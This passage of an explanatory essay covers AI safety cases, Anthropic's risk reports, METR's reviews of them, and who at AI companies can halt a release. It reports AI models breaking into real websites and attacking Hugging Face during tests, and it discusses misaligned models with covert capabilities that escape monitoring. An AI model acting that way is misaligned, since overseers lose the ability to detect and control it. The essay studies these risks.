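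A new system prompt or a new group of users can reopen the case even if the model isn't retrained. If the company introduces voice calls or lets teenagers use the assistant, the top claim no longer covers everyone who uses it. A well-organised safety case at least shows which evidence is out of date. Buhl and colleagues suggest that staff could also consult it during an incident. If a way around the safeguards appears on social media, for example, staff could check whether the case already deals with it.

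### What AI companies publish

AI companies publish several kinds of document that people sometimes confuse with safety cases:

| Document | Main content | What a safety case would add |
|---|---|---|
| System card | Test results for a model | An argument that the results show acceptable safety for a stated use |
| Safety framework | A company's policy on which risks to measure and how to respond | Evidence that a particular system meets the policy |
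| Risk report | An argument about how much risk the company's models pose | A claim about a particular product and its use |

Risk reports are the closest equivalent to safety cases for chatbots. Anthropic published a pilot report in October 2025 to practice for requirements it might later face under its own safety policy (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*). It published broader reports in February and August 2026.

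Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is 186 pages long and covers automated research, chemical and biological weapons, and misaligned models, which act on aims their developer would reject. Anthropic concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned models was low.

Anthropic supports that conclusion with eight claims. It divides the risk into three parts: misalignment it already knows about, unknown misalignment that affects much of what a model does, and unknown misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. Anthropic treats the risk from each part as the likelihood of the misalignment, multiplied by the harm it would cause and the share of that harm Anthropic would fail to prevent.

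Anthropic's first and most important claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do much harm without leaving signs that its monitoring would detect. Several later claims depend on this one, because Anthropic often reasons that it would have seen a problem if one existed.

A hypothetical calculation shows how much a safety case can depend on one claim, such as that the models cannot hide what they do. Suppose that, if the claim is true, the chance of serious hidden misalignment is 5%, the chance that it would lead to a catastrophe if nobody intervened is 10%, and the chance that Anthropic would fail to stop it is 10%. The overall risk is then 0.05%. If the claim is false, the first figure might be 50% and the last 80%, which raises the risk to 4%. Even a 10% chance that the claim is false brings the overall risk to about 0.45%, nine times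 the original estimate.

Anthropic acknowledges this weakness, and the first limitation it lists is that its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that the company also raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" in February to "low" in August, which suggests that it does not treat the report as a formality.

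The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, welcomes how much Anthropic disclosed but doubts parts of its argument. The company lists eight ways misalignment could lead to catastrophe and explains why each is unlikely. Mowshowitz replies that ruling out these dangers provides limited reassurance about ones the company has not thought of. He also doubts that Anthropic would notice a misbehaving model, because it found out only by searching old transcripts that its models had broken into real websites during tests.

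The August report describes another safeguard that failed unnoticed. One of Anthropic's classifiers against chemical and biological misuse had a gap for eleven months, which led the company to revise part of its earlier assessment. A safety case would treat "the classifier is working" as an assumption that someone needs to check regularly.

### What METR could confirm

METR, an independent evaluator, reviewed the misalignment section of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

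The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. They could judge whether the evidence supported the conclusion and compare the internal version with the public one. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. But they could not inspect the monitoring or look for evidence that Anthropic had left out. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or block its publication but did neither.

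Reviewers with more access can check more, but they may not be able to publish what they find. In November METR published two assessments of automated AI research at Anthropic, based partly on extensive non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but found that the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In the companion piece, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it said the information could help other developers move faster. The public therefore has to trust METR's reading of that evidence.

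An outside reviewer can also agree with a conclusion while rejecting the argument for it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February claim that its models posed very little risk by automating research. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one and that the survey was too small to show much. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone. METR agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests, so a company that quoted only the word "agree" would mislead its readers.

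Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to the company to act as its auditor. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has. These are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator, but weaker reasons to dismiss its criticisms, because those were unwelcome to Anthropic and readers can partly check them.

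A more basic problem, according to Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), is that companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that an auditor could verify or falsify, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. The claim about users in crisis is easier to check. Harmful answers do occur, so reviewers with access to the conversations could count them and find out whether the company's figure is wrong.

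### Paperwork and confirmation bias

The best-known criticism of safety cases followed a military accident. In September 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems, the company responsible for the design, had recently completed a safety case for the aircraft. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

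According to Haddon-Cave, the people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for more than 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and did not make this clear to its customer. A chatbot company could make the same mistake if its assistant has talked to millions of people without an obvious disaster. The company has less reason to trust that record than the Nimrod team had, because it rarely learns what happens to users after a conversation.

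Nancy Leveson, who helped create STPA, argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that the safety case format encourages confirmation bias. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and to interpret unclear results in its favour. She wants safety engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe instead.

OpenAI's conflicting results for GPT-5.6 Sol show how this could happen. Someone arguing for release could reasonably say that the simulations were unrealistically harsh, while someone arguing against it could just as reasonably say that the reassuring trials with real users were too small. A manager in a hurry will think a document is complete even if it contains only the first argument.

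### Do the remedies work?

Most proposed remedies give someone the job of challenging the safety case. In the process Buhl and colleagues describe, the writer sends the case to a red team, which looks for faults and can return it for more work. The case reaches the decision-maker only after the red team approves it. AISI also recommends searching for countercases, or arguments that the system is not safe. It adds that a red team's failure to find a problem is weak evidence of safety unless the team was capable and had a real incentive to find one.

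For the crisis case, the company could give crisis line staff a month to elicit harmful answers from the model and pay them a bonus for each one. The staff should write their own test conversations and keep them from the developers, so that nobody can train the model to pass. The company would then publish the staff's best argument against release next to its own argument for it.

Some evidence suggests that outside challenge improves the documents. While reviewing Anthropic's 2025 pilot, METR asked for evidence behind the claims and interviewed staff. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists 9 minor and 3 significant issues, down from 17 and 6 in an earlier draft. Anthropic had corrected many of the problems between the two versions. The drop is only a rough measure of improvement, because some of the issues in the final version were new.

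Psychologists have tested the value of counter-arguments more directly. In 1984 Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston asked students with strong views on the death penalty to evaluate research about it. Telling the students to be fair did little to reduce their bias, but asking them whether they would have judged the same study differently if its results had favoured the other side reduced it greatly. The technique may work less well on people with a product to launch, since the students had no such stake.

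Independent review can also become a formality. The defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser on the Nimrod safety case, and Haddon-Cave found that it had approved work it had not properly checked. He recommended that safety cases be shorter, written by people who know the aircraft, and renamed "risk cases". Few people will read a 186-page report closely enough to find an error in it.

None of this evidence shows that safety cases reduce injuries. Safety cases are most common in industries that also have licences, inspectors and accident investigators, so researchers can't easily separate their effect from that of the other safeguards. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) presents a safety case as a shared understanding of how to manage safety, as well as a document. That is a sensible aim, but the Nimrod case showed that a company can publish the document without having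 the understanding.

### Emotional harm to users

As of early December 2026, no AI company appears to have published a safety case covering emotional harm to its users. Anthropic's risk reports cover only catastrophes. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which criticises AI safety cases from the viewpoint of established safety engineering, notes that much of the research has the same focus.

One reason may be that chatbot companies can't use the simplest safety argument, which is that the model is incapable of causing the harm. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how a developer could argue that a model is not capable enough to pose an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. METR's agreement with Anthropic also rested mainly on what the models could not do. But any model that can hold a conversation can encourage a lonely person's despair, so the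 company has to show that the model rarely does so and that the safeguards work, which requires far more evidence. Buhl and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows how to write a full and correct safety case for frontier AI.

OpenAI has published more of the evidence needed for a safety case than most companies, including tests for self-harm and emotional reliance and an estimate of how many users are in crisis. It has not connected this evidence in an argument with a stated limit.

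## Who can stop a release

A hazard analysis or a safety case changes a product only if someone acts on it. In April 2025, OpenAI's testers felt that an update was slightly off, but the company released it anyway. A better method would have given the testers a stronger argument, but someone else would still have decided whether to release the update.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that a person who is supposed to stop a dangerous system needs information, authority, independence and time. A tester who finds a serious fault on the evening before a launch has the information but not the time.

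### What practitioners said in 2022

*From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) draws on interviews with 30 people at six companies who dealt with the social and ethical risks of machine learning systems. They were eleven researchers, nine advisers and analysts, eight managers and two engineers. The interviews, most about an hour long, took place between June and August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared.

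Participants first described their work. The interviewer then explained FMEA with the example of a car tyre and STPA with the example of a new surgical technique. Each explanation took about five minutes, and a ten-minute discussion followed.

Participants thought both methods would bring useful structure to their work. FMEA resembled exercises that some already did, while STPA drew more attention to the people around a system. They asked how they would apply either method to a system that has no defined use, such as a large language model. One product manager said the methods were "so far from where our engineering culture is at".

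These were first impressions from people with no training in safety engineering, so they reveal little about how well the methods work. The participants knew far more about their own companies, and the obstacles they described would affect any method:

- Companies rewarded product teams for launching, so a team had little reason to welcome an assessment that might delay it.
- Where ethical reviews were optional, teams adopted them unevenly.
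- Responsibility was often unclear. One manager did not know whether researchers or product managers should check that a test dataset was representative.
- The people who assessed a system did not always have the power to act on what they found.

Four of the six companies already had formal review teams or programmes, so having one was not enough to remove these obstacles.

Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic had trouble finding people willing to talk for their earlier, smaller study, *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* (2022). They approached 37 people and interviewed eight, two of whom asked to see the questions first. They suspected that people were nervous about discussing known risks because of legal liability. Some organisations had avoided looking for hazards for the same reason.

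The eight interviewees said that formal hazard analysis was mostly confined to regulated industries. One had invented a method and tried it at a company, which liked the thinking it encouraged but found the method too complicated for its schedule. Another said that colleagues left a designer out of discussions about hazards "because he doesn't have AI in his title". At a chatbot company, a designer might know more than anyone else about how users behave.

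One company paid employees a bonus if a failure they had warned about later happened. This is a poor incentive, because an employee whose warning leads to a timely repair gets nothing. Martelaro and colleagues later expanded the study to 11 interviews and 9 survey responses, which is still a very small sample.

### What has changed since

Both studies are now partly out of date. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies, published up to August 2025, of people who do this work. In the early studies, individual volunteers usually improvised. Since 2023, researchers have found dedicated jobs, routine tests for unfair treatment of different groups, and oversight boards. Some employees have performance targets for documentation.

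More than 120 of the 161 studies in the review report that companies gave this work a lower priority than developing AI products, and the complaint appears in studies from both 2019 and 2025. Startups had the most difficulty. The review provides less evidence about preventing injuries, because it covers many interviews but only two controlled experiments, and the most commonly studied tasks were fairness testing, explaining models' decisions and documentation.

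A company may have a formal oversight structure whose effectiveness is unknown. *The Perils of Agency* (2026) studied 35 IBM developers who build AI agents. IBM had an AI ethics board and governance software at the time, but the study did not directly assess how well these covered the particular risks of agents.

*Organization Matters* (2025) describes interviews with 17 people in China involved in red teaming generative AI, or deliberately trying to make it misbehave. Eleven described tests that began only after developers had built the software, and four described tests that began just before public release. By then, fixing a serious problem requires expensive rework. One tester's boss hinted on the fifth day of testing that the defending team ought to win. An engineer at an online shopping company said the company did not want to be the least compliant in AI safety, but would aim to be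 the second least.

The sample is small, includes university researchers, and may not be representative of OpenAI or Anthropic. Even so, these testers faced much the same obstacles as the North American practitioners of 2022, despite working in a different country and with newer technology.

### Where companies put the authority

A company can give the job of challenging a release to people in different positions:

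| Who reviews the release | Example | Formal power | Known effect on releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who work on the product | OpenAI's Model Behavior team | Can object | OpenAI overrode its objection in April 2025 |
| Separate safety group | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Recommends; the chief executive decides | OpenAI has held models back under this arrangement |
| Board committee | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Can require safeguards or halt a release | Two formally requested delays |
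| Outside assessor | METR, which reviews Anthropic's risk reports | Can criticise and publish | None known |

People who work on the product hear about problems first, but they share its deadlines and often its managers. A separate group is better protected from that pressure, but OpenAI's has no veto. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities. The policy makes the chief executive or a person they designate responsible for "all final decisions", including whether to accept the remaining risk.

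This arrangement can still delay a model. OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra to add safety testing after deciding that its hacking abilities might reach the "critical" level, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). In late September 2026, the company held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) attributes the delay to concerns from OpenAI's own researchers. Staff with doubts fared better than in April 2025, but the framework would also have let the chief executive overrule them.

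The board committee has more formal power. OpenAI announced in 2024 that the committee could delay a release until the company had addressed safety concerns. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, has said it deals with much more than threats to humanity's existence. Fortune (2025) gives a chatbot that harms people's mental health as an example of a release it could stop.

The committee has used this power. Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman* that it had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more information had delayed other models. Kolter also said nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, welcomes this testimony but notes that the public does not know when or why the committee acted. The testimony is still the best evidence that someone other than the chief executive can hold back one of OpenAI's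 models.

The same group doubts that the committee has the resources for its job. Its members are part-time, and the group found no public evidence that they have dedicated staff. Every member except Kolter also sits on the board of the business the committee oversees. The group is not a neutral observer, since it considers the restructuring a major loss for the public, but OpenAI could easily answer the criticism about staffing by publishing how many staff the committee has.

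The committee also depends on company leaders, who brief it on safety tests for "major model releases". OpenAI expected the sycophantic update of April 2025 to have subtle effects, so leaders might not have thought a similar update worth the committee's time.

A company has to decide who can stop a test as well as who can stop a launch, because some dangers arise before there is a release to approve. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 during an internal test. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI repaired the fault and resumed testing on 7 July. It is not publicly known whether the committee heard about these warnings.

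A team may also have to specify that whoever can stop a release must be a person. AI agents are doing more of the work of developing AI, and *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) finds it unclear which decisions companies will always reserve for humans. Anthropic is considering human approval for "certain decisions" but has not said which.

Outside assessors are the most independent but have the least power. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised evaluators the same access as employees. METR could not inspect Anthropic's monitoring when it reviewed the company's August risk report, and the promised access should help with that. But even with it, evaluators cannot block a launch. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that companies could later give an outsider that power by contract.

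They also propose judging any such arrangement by whether the company names the person who decides, gives the date the arrangement began, publishes a number that others can check, and shows that someone has used or tested the power to stop a release. Without that last item, they write, the power is "a claim, not a fact". For the published number, they prefer a count of decisions that changed after a challenge, because a good objection often leads to a repair long before anyone has to halt a launch.

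A company that has never stopped a release could test its approval process by submitting a deliberately flawed model, without warning the reviewers, to see whether anyone holds it back.

### How expertise arrives

Anyone with the authority to stop a release also needs to be able to recognise a hazard. The most direct solution is to hire specialists, as Uber did after its fatal crash. AI companies now have responsible-AI engineers, ethicists and policy analysts, but Deng and colleagues report that their teams are often severely understaffed, particularly in design and in roles that deal with users.

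Specialists can also leave. OpenAI's head of safety systems announced their departure days before the Hugging Face attack. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who trained models at Anthropic, resigned and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". A resignation can alert the public to a danger, but the company also loses someone who might have objected to the next release.

Clinicians usually join as advisers. OpenAI used them to define good and bad replies to people in crisis. *Organization Matters* describes a Chinese therapy chatbot whose developers invited psychologists to guide its training. Standard psychological questionnaires confused or annoyed some users when a chatbot sent them, so the team shortened the questionnaires. If testers showed signs of distress, the team arranged for a counsellor to contact them.

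Shortening a questionnaire may keep impatient users from giving up, but the short version might miss an illness that the original would detect. A psychologist who understands that risk should have a say in whether the team can use it. But advisers often have too little time for this. The studies reviewed by Deng and colleagues describe experts who were expensive, busy, or unable to fit into a product's schedule. They also describe privacy rules that kept developers from sharing data with clinicians.

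Google trained its reliability engineers in hazard analysis. They already understood its systems, and an exhausted error budget was an accepted reason for them to stop releases. At a chatbot company, similar engineers would know how to halt a rollout but would need help judging a conversation about suicide.

Consultants can introduce a method, but staff have to keep using it after the consultants leave. Martelaro and colleagues interviewed a consultant whose client struggled to train and support its employees in STPA. A small chatbot company would probably get more from one clinician who attends every release meeting than from a large panel that meets twice a year.

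### Pressure from outside

Laws can strengthen employees who want more caution. Deng and colleagues found that staff often win support by pointing to regulations, including ones not yet in effect. Regulators can also protect a particular reviewer. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware preserved the safety committee's role and required directors to consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits, when making safety decisions.

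Laws that require companies to publish safety frameworks have a less predictable effect. California can penalise a company under SB 53 for breaking its own framework. In May 2026 OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework to comply with that law and the EU's code of practice. Not For Private Gain calls it a weaker version of OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework, which commits the company to stop developing a model once it reaches a critical level of capability, and to work with outside testers. The new framework omits the first commitment and says only that OpenAI "may" seek outside input.

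The company therefore makes its strongest promises in the document that the state is less able to enforce. A law that punishes broken promises encourages companies to promise less, unless it also sets a demanding minimum.

Illinois will go further by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Annual audits are too infrequent to control individual updates, but auditors could still find out whether managers routinely overrule objections, if the objections were written down. Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend that companies, before acting on a decision, record who made it, who challenged it and what the challengers said.

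A manager may hesitate to ignore a written warning that a jury could read in a later lawsuit. The same risk may also lead the manager to discourage staff from writing warnings, much as some organisations avoided looking for hazards. That is harder to do when a regulator requires a written record.

### Fast release or slow approval

The best argument for fast release is that delay can also hurt people, because everyone keeps using the more dangerous model while reviewers examine a safer one.

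Suppose a chatbot gives 100 harmful replies a day. An update has a 90% chance of halving that number, and a 10% chance of containing a hidden flaw that raises it to 1,000. The company can spend 60 days on a review that is certain to find any flaw, or release the update now and roll it back if a flaw appears. These are the harmful replies over the 60 days, with invented figures:

| Decision | If the update is good | If it is flawed | Expected total |
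|---|---|---|---|
| Review for 60 days | 6,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Release now, roll back a flaw after 4 days | 3,000 | 9,600 | 3,660 |
| Release now, roll back a flaw after 30 days | 3,000 | 33,000 | 6,000 |
| Release now, miss a flaw for all 60 days | 3,000 | 60,000 | 8,700 |

If the team can roll back quickly, fast release prevents more than a third of the harm, even though the example favors review by assuming that it never misses anything. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update about that quickly. Real use also exposes failures that no reviewer would have imagined.

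Reviewers may also have the wrong incentives. If a company blames them for harmful releases but never for harmful delays, they will block releases too often. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this to a surgeon who keeps their death rate low by turning away the sickest patients.

The argument for fast release depends on noticing the flaw quickly. In the example, fast release loses its advantage if noticing the flaw takes 30 days. One of Anthropic's server bugs in 2025 lasted about that long, and a flaw that appears only in private conversations could easily last longer.

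The table also gives all harmful replies equal weight. A good update might prevent thousands of tactless answers, while a flawed one might encourage a few people to kill themselves, and a rollback can't undo any resulting deaths. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that when a decision can't be reversed, control is meaningful only if someone can intervene beforehand.

OpenAI used this reasoning in 2025 when it delayed, for the second time, a model whose weights anyone would be able to download. The company can withdraw a model from ChatGPT, but "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back," it explained, according to AINews.

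How long approval takes should depend on whether the company would notice a failure quickly and could undo the harm. A correction to a wrong helpline number should go out the same day. A feature that lets the chatbot remember months of conversations with a suicidal teenager should wait until someone who can block the release has seen the evidence.
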